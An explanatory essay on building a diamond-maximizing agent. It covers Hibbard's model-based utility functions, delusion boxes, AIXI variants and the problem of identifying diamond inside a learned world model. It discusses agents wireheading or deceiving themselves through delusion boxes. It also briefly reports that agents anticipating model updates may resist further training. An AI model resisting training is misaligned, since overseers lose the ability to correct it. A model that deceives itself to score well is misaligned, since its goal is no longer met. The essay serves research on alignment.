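The percept is the same in both rows, so `camera_utility` would score them equally. `model_utility` doesn't, because according to the model, the photograph would have produced this image whether or not the press worked. The image is therefore no evidence about the press, and the probability stays at 0.5. The agent only had to learn how cameras work for this to happen, so no explicit rule against photographs was needed.

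The same goes for Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Hibbard did not dispute their results, which concern utility functions computed only from observations. His function also uses the agent's actions, so if the history shows that the agent turned the box on, what the box displays no longer counts as evidence.

### Three variables and a guess

Hibbard tested the idea on a world small enough to check by hand. It has three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is either 1 or 0. At every step they change as follows:

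$$s_t=\begin{cases} r_{t-1}\ \text{xor}\ v_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.99\\ \text{the opposite} & \text{with probability } 0.01\end{cases}\qquad r_t=s_{t-1}\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}$$

The "xor" of two values is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. As long as the 1% event doesn't happen, the world normally goes round a cycle of seven states:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
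| *s* (observed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *r* (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *v* (observed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(If all three variables are 0, they stay at 0 until the 1% event restarts the cycle.)

The agent has two sensors, *o* and *p*, which normally display the environment variables *s* and *v*. It also sets four switches at every step. Switch *b* is the delusion box, and while it is on, the sensors display the settings of switches *c* and *d* instead. Switch *a* is the agent's guess at *r*, "the environment variable that is not observed". The utility is 1 when the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. None of the switches affects *s*, *r* or *v*, so the agent can increase its utility only by guessing more accurately.

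The agent doesn't know these rules at first. Hibbard gives it a training period, in which its only task is to learn a model, and then switches it to the real goal. It can learn that something is hidden because two sensors have only four possible combinations of readings, too few to distinguish the seven positions in the cycle. It can also turn the box on for a few steps and then off again. The sensors usually resume the cycle at the right place, so something other than the sensors must have stored its position.

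Hibbard wrote a short program to check that the agent would find the right rules. It tried 1,458 simple candidates without the noise, and only the true rules fit, apart from a version with the two xor inputs swapped. He presented this part as an argument and not a proof, because the random flips could correlate by chance with something irrelevant, such as the agent's guesses, and lead the agent to a wrong model.

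Once the agent has the right model, its expected utility at each step is the probability that its guess is correct. With the sensors on, the guess is always correct, because the hidden *r* is a copy of the previous *s*, which the agent has just seen.

If the agent turns the box on for one step, it misses one value of *s*. It can still work out what that value should have been from the earlier readings, but there is a 1% chance that the value flipped, so its next guess is right with probability 0.99. Hibbard's proof needs only the fact that accuracy falls. The exact figures follow from his equations:

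| Steps spent with the box on | Chance that the next guess is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.971 |
| 5 | 0.961 |
| 100 | 0.66 |

The second step doesn't make the guess less accurate, because the value the agent needs still depends on only one possible flip. After three steps, it depends on two. The guess is right if neither flip happened or if both did and cancelled out, which has a probability of 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. As the number of possible flips grows, the chance of a correct guess approaches 0.5.

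The agent therefore leaves the box off. An agent in the same world whose goal was for sensor *o* to read 1 would turn the box on, because the box can make *o* read 1 at every step, while *s* is 1 only half the time in the long run.

### Why a diamond maximizer would look

Hibbard concluded from the example that agents like this need more accurate estimates of their environment to maximize their utility, so they have to keep observing it. He made an exception for a completely predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. In the example, a noise rate of zero would keep the chance at 1 in every row of the table, and the agent would be indifferent to whether the box was on.

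The lesson applies better to the guessing game than to diamond. The game rewards knowledge directly, because an agent that knows *r* scores 1 and one that has no idea scores 0.5. Knowing how much diamond there is does not make more of it. In the press example, looking through the camera gives a utility of 4.9 carats half the time and 0.1 carats the other half, when the image shows an empty press. The average is 2.5 carats, which is what the agent expected before it looked.

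A diamond maximizer would still make observations, but only because it can act on them, for instance by running a failed press again. It avoids putting up the photograph because doing so makes no diamond, which is a simpler reason than the one Hibbard gave. The agent also cannot plan to fool itself into a higher estimate. Its model takes into account that it arranged the evidence, so the estimate it expects to have afterwards is the same as its current one.

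Hibbard's second example is more like the camera example. A variable *s* keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent has to predict it one step ahead. The agent has a sensor *o* that displays *s*, and a delusion box that can make *o* display anything. With the box off, the agent can be certain of three predictions in four and has an even chance of getting the fourth right, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps the box on, the average falls to 0.5.

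The goal in this example is to predict "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent is honest only if that phrase refers to *s*. Under a very similar interpretation, the phrase refers to the sensor reading *o*, and the agent could then turn on the box, make the sensor display whatever it had predicted, and score 1 every time.

### Changing the goal or the model

Hibbard proved that, under three assumptions, an agent that can rewrite itself won't switch to a utility function that photographs satisfy, because it judges the change by its current utility function. A successor that sat looking at photographs would make very little diamond, so the present agent has no reason to create one. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or alter its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The sealed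 computer in the simplified version of the task satisfies the second assumption.

The agent might also tamper with its model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls Hibbard's approach "belief-based rewards" and uses causal diagrams to work out what such an agent has an incentive to influence. An agent that takes into account that its later actions will follow from its later model may have a reason to keep the model as it is, even by resisting further training, whereas an agent that plans as though the model will never change has no reason to influence it. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private to the agent.

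### When the model is wrong about diamond

A utility computed from a model can only be as good as the model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) acknowledged this but thought inaccurate models would cause simpler failures first. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

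That reply covers models that make bad predictions. But a model can predict every percept correctly and still get the amount of diamond wrong, because the agent selects its models only by how well they predict percepts and how short they are.

Suppose the agent launches a probe that will turn a distant galaxy's carbon into diamond and never send back a signal. One program simulates the galaxy in full. Another leaves out everything that will never affect the agent's percepts. Both predict the same percepts forever, but the second contains no diamond in that galaxy. An agent that relied on it would have no reason to launch the probe, and would make diamond only in places it expected to receive signals from again.

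How serious this is depends on the computer. If the outside universe is computable, AIXI should give the full simulation most of the weight, because a program that applies the same laws everywhere will probably be shorter than one that adds a rule about what to skip.

The problem is worse if the universe is as hard to compute as the agent, or can't be computed at all. The true program then isn't among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent has to rely on approximations. The best approximation for predicting percepts may be a poor one for counting diamond, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to be related. The simplified version of the task, with one enormous computer in a much simpler universe, largely avoids this added difficulty.

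### AIXI with any utility function

The guessing game involves one small model, and Hibbard said he was arguing from examples and had no proof for a broad class of agents. Wyeth and Hutter give a more general treatment for AIXI itself in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025). They replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories, where "continuous" means roughly that events far enough in the future make only a tiny difference to the score. They prove that a best policy then always exists.

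If the utility function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can collect a reward once, and it gets 1 − 1/*t* if it does so at step *t*. That is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. The agent can always get more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

Arbital's definition adds up atom-years of diamond without a discount, so in a universe that never ends, the far future counts as much as the present and the utility function isn't continuous. The programmer would have to add a discount or a final date for the theorem to apply.

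Much of the paper deals with a technical problem that also affects a diamond maximizer. Some of AIXI's hypotheses output percepts for a while and then stop, and the programmer has to decide what value to assign a history that breaks off. The agent may have died, or the hypothesis may just have nothing more to predict, so that the agent doesn't know what comes next. In the second case, Wyeth and Hutter cautiously assume the worst possible continuation.

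Whether an ending is treated as death or as ignorance can reverse what the agent does. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, no reward follows it, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If an ending means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives 1 per step because this environment has no lower reward, and always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. Neither rule is obviously right for a diamond maximizer, since diamonds it has already made will go on existing after its last percept.

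Wyeth and Hutter also show that under the ignorance reading, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below if it can approximate the utility function from below. Under the death reading, this sometimes fails.

All these results take the utility function as given. They show that AIXI could pursue a suitable function for diamond if somebody supplied one. In a note on the paper *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth wrote that he did not imagine it was easy to write down a safe and useful utility function, and that the paper does not address the problem directly.

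Anja Heinisch had reached the same point in 2012, as a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Universal agents and utility functions*, she replaced AIXI's rewards with a function of the history. She called this safer than a reward system but strictly harder to set up, because the programmer has to know the function in advance. She considered the really hard question to be "how to recognize and describe the patterns we value in the universe".

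### A description that fits exactly one thing

In the guessing game, Hibbard answered that question with "the environment variable that is not observed". This works because the sensors display two of the three variables in the learned model. The phrase would fit two variables if the agent lost sensor *p*, since both *r* and *v* would then be hidden, and none if it gained a sensor for *r*. Hibbard called such phrases specifications. He acknowledged that a specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match.

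How well a designer can write a specification depends on what they know about the environment beforehand, and Hibbard distinguished three cases:

- The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess. They can write the model and the utility function together, and nothing needs matching.
- The designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex to program in advance. Hibbard put the physical world here.
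- The designer knows nothing about the environment. A model-based utility function is then impossible.

He concluded that his approach "will not work with arbitrary environments", although it should work for agents designed to act in the physical world. He also argued that the third case is hard for other approaches too, because a reward that reliably guides the agent already contains a great deal of knowledge about the environment, and choosing a good function of the observations also requires such knowledge.

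For the physical world, Hibbard allowed specifications to take almost any form, including text, images, sounds, tables of numbers and mathematical descriptions. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the specification might identify him by a name, an address and some photographs. Hibbard did not explain how a program would match a specification to a learned model. He assumed that algorithms for this exist, and pointed to the research on recognizing people and objects.

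The programmer could start with photographs of diamonds and have the agent look for whatever in its model produces such images. Real diamonds produce them, but so do cubic zirconia, printed pictures and certain patterns of charge in the camera's sensor. This is the same choice as the one between *s* and *o*, with many more candidates.

Measuring density would narrow down which objects in the model are diamond. Diamond has a density of about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre, while cubic zirconia's is nearly 6. But the program must first find mass and volume in the model, and each of those needs a specification too.

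The definition from Arbital seems better than either, because it describes diamond itself and not its effects on instruments. It is also easy to turn into code:

```
def count_diamond(z, model):
    return sum(1 for atom in z.atoms
               if atom.protons == 6
               and sum(n.protons == 6 for n in atom.bonded_to) == 4)
```

This function counts atoms at one moment, and the full definition would sum over time. It runs if the model keeps a list called `atoms` and records the protons and bonds of each one. Hibbard could rely on something similar in the guessing game because he had decided beforehand that the agent would build its model from true-or-false variables. But AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs that reproduce the percepts, and most of them have no list of atoms.

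## Finding diamond inside the program's hypotheses

AIXI judges a hypothesis only by the percepts it prints and by its length. The programmer knows what the printed bits mean because they have to match the bits that arrive from the webcam. Everything else in the program is unlabelled. Its memory may hold a model of the world accurate down to the atom, but the programmer doesn't know the model's format or where in it to look for diamond. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, this is the central difficulty in making AIXI-tl maximize diamond.

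### Model, predict, rank

In a sketch that Soares called wildly simplified, a program that acts in a complex world has to do three things. It models the world from its percepts, predicts what would follow from each plan, and ranks the predicted outcomes. For a diamond maximizer, that might look like this:

```
def choose(history):
    hypotheses = consistent_programs(history)             # model
    def score(plan):
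        return sum(weight(q) * diamond_in(run(q, plan))   # predict and rank
                   for q in hypotheses)
    return max(PLANS, key=score)[0]
```

A hypercomputer can list the programs that agree with the history, weight them by length and run them on every plan. `run` returns the complete contents of a program's memory at every step, and `diamond_in` has to turn that record into an amount of diamond. Instead of `diamond_in`, an ordinary AIXI agent uses a much easier function that reads the reward from the printed percepts. The programmers can write it by hand because they built the reward channel.

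The missing function belongs in the ranking step, but Soares traced the problem to the modelling step, which produces models that nobody can inspect. "Where in the data structure are the carbon atoms?" he asked. He admitted that optimizing facts in a model, not just expected percepts, may sound basic. But MIRI had found neither a deep insight nor a clever hack that would turn the idea into an algorithm.

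A tray with four slots is enough to show why `diamond_in` is hard to write. Each slot holds one diamond or nothing, and the tray starts empty. The agent can press "add" or "remove", and its only sensor reads 1 when the tray is full and 0 otherwise. All three of these programs predict every sensor reading correctly:

| What the program stores | Effect of "add" | Effect of "remove" | When it prints 1 | Memory with three diamonds on the tray |
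|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of filled slots | Up by 1, to at most 4 | Down by 1, to at least 0 | At 4 | 3 |
| The number of empty slots | Down by 1, to at least 0 | Up by 1, to at most 4 | At 0 | 1 |
| Every button press so far | Lengthens the list | Lengthens the list | When replaying the list fills the tray | add, add, remove, add, add |

Suppose `diamond_in` returns the stored number. This works for the program that stores the number of filled slots. For the program that stores the number of empty slots, it gives an empty tray the top score of 4, so the agent would clear the tray. The two programs are about equally long, so AIXI would give them about the same weight. With *n* diamonds on the tray, the average score is 0.5 × *n* + 0.5 × (4 − *n*), which is 2 for every *n*, so the agent has no preference. The program that stores button presses contains no such number for `diamond_in`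 to return.

Anyone who read the code of these programs would see the difference at once, but `diamond_in` has to work for every program that predicts the percepts, and nobody will read most of them.

In one of Arbital's examples, such a program simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilization that has evolved there, and motivates it to predict the webcam's next bit from the earlier ones. To get an amount of diamond from this program, `diamond_in` would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and look for a concept that resembles diamond. Even then, this would work only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there is in the agent's own world. The simulated universe may also contain a lot of diamond, which should not be counted.

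### Is this only undecidability?

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of input-output behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. So `diamond_in` may be just another uncomputable function, and the diamond task may add nothing to what computer scientists already knew.

The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it is about behaviour, and the three tray programs behave identically and differ only in what they store. Questions about storage can be undecidable too. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a certain memory cell will ever contain a 6. Such an algorithm could also be used to determine whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

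These limits don't apply to AIXI-tl, because its programs have a maximum length and running time. If they must be shorter than 20 bits, there are 1,048,575 of them. An agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of 30 cycles can act in about a billion ways, so there are about 10¹⁵ runs in total, all of which stop. The computer can check each one to see whether the cell ever contains a 6.

A hypercomputer in the strong sense could answer such questions even for programs without limits, but someone has to state them exactly. We can ask it whether a program ever stops, because computer scientists have defined stopping. We can't yet ask it whether a program represents more than 10²² atoms of diamond, because someone must first define "represent" in terms of bits.

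The machine also can't find the definition by trying every possible one. The number-storing tray programs each have five possible states, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to label each program's states with the amounts 0 to 4. A hypercomputer can easily list all 120, but to choose between them it needs a test that only the correct labelling passes.

### When almost anything counts as diamond

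The programmer could test each labelling's structure by requiring that one button raises the amount by one, up to 4, and the other lowers it by one, down to 0. Of the 120 labellings, only the correct one and its mirror image pass. In the mirror image, "remove" is the button that adds diamonds.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves a similar result for trained models. Under certain conditions, including normally distributed hidden states and enough variety in the agent's actions, the best-scoring model recovers the true hidden state up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or a reflection). If the hidden state is a single number, the model recovers either that number or its negative. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) points out that without such a guarantee, a learned representation may fail to match the truth "even with infinite data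 and computation".

Diamond has much more structure than a tray. The programmer could define it as things of one kind, each joined to exactly four others of that kind, and have `diamond_in` search the program's memory for anything that fits, but too many things would fit. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who held that science tells us only about the structure of the world. *Structural Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that any large enough collection of things has a given structure under some relation.

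In neopentane, one carbon atom is bonded to four others. Any five memory cells can represent these atoms if we choose one cell as the middle and declare it joined to the other four. There are 1,260 ways to do this with ten cells and about 41 trillion with a thousand. A whole crystal can be represented the same way with more cells. If `diamond_in` accepts any relation that somebody could define on the cells, the amount of diamond it finds depends only on how much memory the program has. The philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman reached the same conclusion about Russell's view, under which "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things there are.

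*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes two readings of the objection. In the first, we know only that some relation with the right pattern exists, which tells us little more than how many objects there are. In the second, we know a particular structure, so we know a great deal about how the objects are related but not which objects they are. The programmer of a diamond maximizer is in the second position, since the code of a hypothesis determines which cells affect which. But the agent needs to know which objects are the diamonds, and in the tray example even the full pattern of transitions left two possible answers.

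#### Putnam's rock

The programmer could also require the objects to behave like carbon, forming and breaking bonds when carbon atoms would. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such requirements are surprisingly easy to meet. Chalmers (1996) critiques his argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Putnam considered an ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, so we can divide the period into seven one-minute stages. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. If we label the rock's odd-numbered stages "A" and the others "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine would. Similarly, we could interpret any program whose memory state never repeats as representing the growth of a diamond, by labelling its successive states "one atom", "two atoms" and so on.

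Chalmers objected that such labels describe only what happened on one occasion, whereas a system that implements a machine must also behave correctly in situations that never came up. He then found that two simple additions to a system get round his objection: a dial that stays wherever it is set, and a memory of all past inputs. A system with both implements every finite machine that has the same input-output behaviour. A device that always prints 0 would then count as one that tests whether each number is prime and prints 0 whatever the result.

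Many of AIXI's hypotheses will record the agent's actions, like the tray program that stores button presses. In the example of the probe sent to a distant galaxy, one program simulated the galaxy and another left it out but predicted the same percepts. If the second program records the agent's actions and has a spare cell to serve as a dial, it also implements a finite version of the first. A `diamond_in` that accepts such mappings could find the galaxy's diamond in the second program, which nobody would say contains it.

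Chalmers's solution is to require a system's state to have parts. Each part of the machine must correspond to its own region of the system, and each region must change as the machine's rules specify, given the state of the other regions. For a complicated machine, very few systems will do this by accident.

This stricter rule would stop `diamond_in` from finding diamond everywhere, but it would also make it miss diamond in good models. A program that stores "3 filled slots" has no separate region for each slot, so the rule finds no diamonds in it. The rule would also fail on a program that saves space by recording a crystal as "a cube of carbon, one millimetre on each side" and works out the individual atoms only when necessary.

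#### Neural networks and simple mappings

The same difficulty appears in work on real AI systems. Researchers sometimes explain a neural network by mapping its internal activity onto the variables of an algorithm. They then change part of that activity and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a mapping that passes this test exists for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, provided the mapping can be as complicated as necessary.

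In one experiment, language models had to name the recipient in sentences where one person hands something to another. With a complicated mapping, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched even models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the network's activity, the match came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. The proof shows that finding some mapping isn't enough to establish what a program represents, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

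The programmer could therefore ask for the simplest mapping. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* makes a related suggestion for physical computers, defining a system's natural computation as the one that gives the most computing power for the least overhead. In the tray example, the simplest mapping is wrong. When the program stores the number of empty slots, the shortest rule returns that number, while the correct rule subtracts it from 4. A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* raised a similar worry about large predictors. The correct translation from such a program may be complicated, so a strong demand for simplicity could exclude it.

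The sensor would identify the correct number for the tray, because that number is highest when the sensor reads 1. Some philosophers answer Newman similarly, by keeping terms that apply to both observed and unobserved things. But this brings back Hibbard's matching step, in which the programmer must already know how diamond affects the instruments. The tray's sensor responds only to diamonds, but a camera responds to other things too.

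### A universe made only of atoms

All these problems arise because a hypothesis can be any program, so the programmer could avoid them by allowing only one kind. Arbital describes an agent built this way, called AIXI-atomic. Its imaginary programmer knows the physics of about 1900, including atoms but not atomic nuclei. Every hypothesis must simulate a universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a type, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. If the `count_diamond` function checks for type 6 instead of six protons, it can run on every hypothesis.

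Arbital makes two concessions to get the agent started. First, the programmer may add special rules until the simulations reproduce everything people have observed so far, because the physics of 1900 can't explain even some familiar things. For example, it predicts that a hot oven should give off unlimited ultraviolet light. Second, each simulated universe contains a single hypercomputer, and the agent knows how to convert the simulated light that reaches its webcam into pixels. This is needed because a description of a universe's atoms doesn't specify where the agent is.

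The agent then works like AIXI, except that it maximizes the expected amount of diamond instead of reward. If the real universe were made of classical atoms, the agent would be a diamond maximizer.

In our universe, the agent might do well until its laboratories observe something new about atomic nuclei. It can't adopt nuclear physics, because none of its hypotheses contain nuclei. It could instead move to a hypothesis with one more special rule, or to one in which an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

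Suppose, for illustration, that each new kind of experiment needs 500 bits of special rules, while the enormous computer takes 20,000 bits to describe and covers every experiment. After 40 kinds of experiment, the two explanations are equally long. After 50, the explanation with the enormous computer is 5,000 bits shorter and has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. It is the simplest theory the agent can consider, though it seems absurd to us.

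Under this theory, the diamonds in the agent's factories are patterns in the computer's memory, like jewels in a video game. `count_diamond` counts only diamond made of atoms the theory treats as real, which make up the computer and its surroundings, so the factories' output adds nothing to the score. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe, and according to Arbital, it is far from obvious what it would then do.

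A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, but no part of the program makes that inference. De Blanc (2011) pointed out that atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum worldview, and that an agent's ontology may not include them at all.

#### Why a probability of 0.999999 makes no difference

Allowing quantum hypotheses wouldn't help if `count_diamond` stayed the same. A quantum universe has no list of classical atoms, so suppose that the function gives all such universes the same score *c*, whatever the agent does. Let *p* be the total probability of the quantum hypotheses, and let *V*(*a*) be the amount of diamond to expect from action *a* if the universe consists of classical atoms. The expected utility of *a* is then

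$$EU(a)=p\,c+(1-p)\,V(a)$$

The term *pc* is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action comes out on top. As long as *p* is less than 1, the agent picks the action with the highest *V*(*a*). Here is an example in which the agent is almost certain that the universe is quantum:

| Action | Score if the universe is quantum (probability 0.999999) | Score if it is made of classical atoms (probability 0.000001) | Expected utility |
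|---|---|---|---|
| Run the diamond presses | 0 | 1 carat | 0.000001 |
| Flash lights at the sky, in case someone outside the enormous computer responds with diamonds | 0 | 5 carats | 0.000005 |

The agent flashes the lights. If the constant were 1,000,000 instead of 0, the expected utilities would be 999,999.000001 and 999,999.000005, and the agent would still flash the lights.

Arbital notes that assigning a constant utility to a class of universes leads to exactly the same behaviour as assigning that class a probability of zero. It therefore describes AIXI-atomic as an agent that cares only about fundamental carbon, meaning carbon that isn't made of anything smaller. Better evidence can't correct this, since it only changes *p*.

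The two examples involve different problems. In the tray example, the programmer knows what a diamond is but not how the hypothesis represents it, which Arbital calls an unknown representation. In AIXI-atomic, the representation is known but the programmer was wrong about what diamond is made of, which is an unknown substrate. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats ontology identification as an umbrella term for many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods.

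### Is today's physics good enough?

Physicists now know about nuclei, electrons and quantum fields, so a programmer could rebuild AIXI-atomic with hypotheses made of quantum fields and a `count_diamond` that recognizes six-proton nuclei in them. Arbital concedes that this version might not fail in the same way, but adds that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century.

If the agent discovered something beneath quantum fields, it would explain the discovery by positing an enormous computer made of quantum fields, for the same reason as before. It would then lose interest in its factories, even though the new physics probably wouldn't change how carbon bonds in them. An agent with unlimited computing power and its own laboratories seems more likely than we are to make such a discovery.

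#### Simulating every design

A proposal from 2022 avoids this by leaving out the learning agent. It uses the hypercomputer to simulate the universe and test every possible machine in it:

```
def best_design():
    worlds = [w for w in STARTING_STATES if fits_known_facts(run(w))]
    return max(DESIGNS,
               key=lambda d: average(count_diamond(run(w, d)) for w in worlds))
```

Physicists write a simulator based on the best laws they have. They also supply a list of facts, such as roughly how much of some material there is on Earth and the exact readings from sensors around the planet. The hypercomputer runs the simulator from every possible early state of the universe, through billions of years, and discards the histories that contradict these facts.

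It then considers every possible setting of the memory of an ordinary supercomputer. For each one, it simulates what would happen if somebody switched that machine on, and counts the resulting diamond. A one-gigabyte memory has about 10 to the power 2.4 billion settings. An unphysically large computer could easily simulate them all, though no real one could. People then build the machine with the setting that produced the most diamond in simulation. It would probably be some kind of intelligent agent, because a list of instructions for every part of the universe would never fit into a gigabyte.

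The proposal has no opaque hypotheses because the physicists wrote the simulator. They know how it stores carbon and can write `count_diamond` to match. Whether the proposal would work depends on the starting state, the machine's location and the laws of physics.

#### The starting state

*To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning* objects to alignment schemes that locate people or machines by computing the history of the universe. It argues that a computer that tracks every particle can't fit inside the universe it simulates, and that the world is chaotic, so the smallest error in the starting state soon spoils the result. For instance, an error of one part in 10³⁰ that doubled every day would be as large as the quantity itself after about 100 days.

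The diamond task removes the first difficulty by supplying a computer larger than any that could fit in our universe. Chaos remains a problem, because no set of facts will determine a single starting state. But a commenter on the post pointed out that a range of guesses can be enough. We may not know what a neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday, but we know that some thoughts were more likely than others. The critic eventually agreed that the schemes don't fail in the way the post had described, but still insisted that nobody could ever recover every detail of the past.

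Chaos is not a fatal objection, because the code above averages over all the surviving histories. These histories would disagree about the weather and the positions of distant molecules. A machine that depended on such details would do badly in most of them, so it would do worse on average than one that could adapt to whatever it found. The programmer would still have to decide how much weight to give each history.

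#### Finding the machine

Using the simulator also requires knowing where to put the new machine. The critic would prefer schemes that look for the machine within a limited region of space and time, without starting from the beginning of the universe.

The sensor readings help here, because a long enough record is almost unique. If there are 10¹²⁰ possible places and times for a sensor, the probability that a random 1,000-bit record would appear at any of them by accident is about 10⁻¹⁸¹. But the physicists would have to describe a sensor in terms of simulated matter. They would have to do the same for any fact about people, and "about eight billion humans" is much harder to express in atoms than "diamond" is. Records also don't rule out deliberate copies, such as a distant civilization's reproduction of the Earth's sensor data.

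The real universe also contains the hypercomputer, so an exact simulation would have to include a hypercomputer running the same simulation, which would include another hypercomputer, and so on without end. The proposal avoids this by putting the computer in a sealed box and treating the inside as empty until the box opens. This adds little restriction, because the simplified version of the diamond task already seals the computer off.

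#### The laws

The laws of physics are the most serious problem. Physicists have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. Even without gravity, the known particles are hard to simulate on a computer. The usual method replaces continuous space with a grid, or lattice, but this gives some particles unwanted duplicates, a problem called fermion doubling. Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, reported that there are methods for dealing with this, but no proof that any of them always works. Some experts told him that a lattice simulation of the full Standard Model, the current theory of particles, might be within reach.

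An approximate simulator would be fine for testing a few sensible designs, but this search tries every design and keeps whichever scores highest. Suppose one design in 10¹⁰⁰ triggers an error that makes the simulator count diamond where there is none. Among 10 to the power 2.4 billion designs, an immense number would trigger such errors, and some would probably outscore every design that really produces diamond. The danger is greater if the simulator is too coarse to track individual atoms and has to identify diamond by its bulk properties, because then anything with those properties counts as diamond.

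Averaging over the surviving histories doesn't remove such errors, since all the simulations use the same laws. The programmers could reject scores that exceed the available carbon and stop at the first design that reaches, say, 80% of that limit. This helps only if designs that would really make that much diamond are more common than designs that exploit an error, and nobody knows whether they are.

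The opposite error is less harmful. A design that would make more diamond by using undiscovered physics does badly in the simulator, so the search doesn't select it. The selected agent would make less diamond than the best possible agent could, but perhaps still a very large amount.

If the laws were complete and the simulator exact, this program would come close to solving the simplified version of the task. As things stand, physicists would have to keep correcting the simulator and rewrite `count_diamond` each time a discovery changed the theory of what carbon is made of. They would also have to finish this work before the search began, because the search uses whatever definition it has at the start.

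## Keeping hold of diamond when the world model changes

A person who learned about atomic nuclei would redefine carbon atoms as nuclei with six protons and go on making diamonds, but AIXI-atomic can't redefine carbon this way. Yudkowsky uses the term "rebinding" for attaching an old goal to the terms of a changed world model.

Writing "six protons" into the program would handle only this discovery. The next might be about what protons consist of, and the programmer can't list discoveries that nobody has made. The program needs a rule that takes the old model, the new model and the old goal, and returns "six protons" in this case and something equally sensible in the next. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* proposed a formula for a small class of models in 2011, so Arbital's later claim that nobody had any candidate was a little too strong.

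### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model receives one of the agent's actions, moves to a new hidden state and outputs a percept. Two kinds of table describe the model completely. For each action *x*, the table *Tˣ* gives the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. The table *A* gives the probability of each percept in each state.

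The programmer understands the old model, number 0, and has written a utility function *U₀* for its states by hand. The agent now has a better model, number 1, with the same actions and percepts but different states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each new state into old ones. The map can be uncertain, so it may send a new state half to one old state and half to another. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average over its translations:

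$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

He wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match them perfectly, and if they are nearly the same, φ should be nearly a perfect match. To measure this he added a second map that goes from old states to new ones. He wrote it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. The method picks the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

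$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

The products read from right to left. In the first term, we start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of action *x*, and translate the prediction back. We then compare that with the new model's direct prediction. The second term compares the percepts that the new model predicts for the agent in each state with those that the old model predicts after translation. The last two terms are the same tests with the models swapped.

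*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that really follow another. If an outcome is certain and the translation gives it probability *p*, the cost is log₂(1/*p*) bits. That is 0 for *p* = 1, one bit for *p* = 0.5, and infinite for *p* = 0. De Blanc adds up the costs over all starting states. (The printed formula has an extra factor in both percept terms, which makes the sizes of the tables disagree. The version above follows his description in words.)

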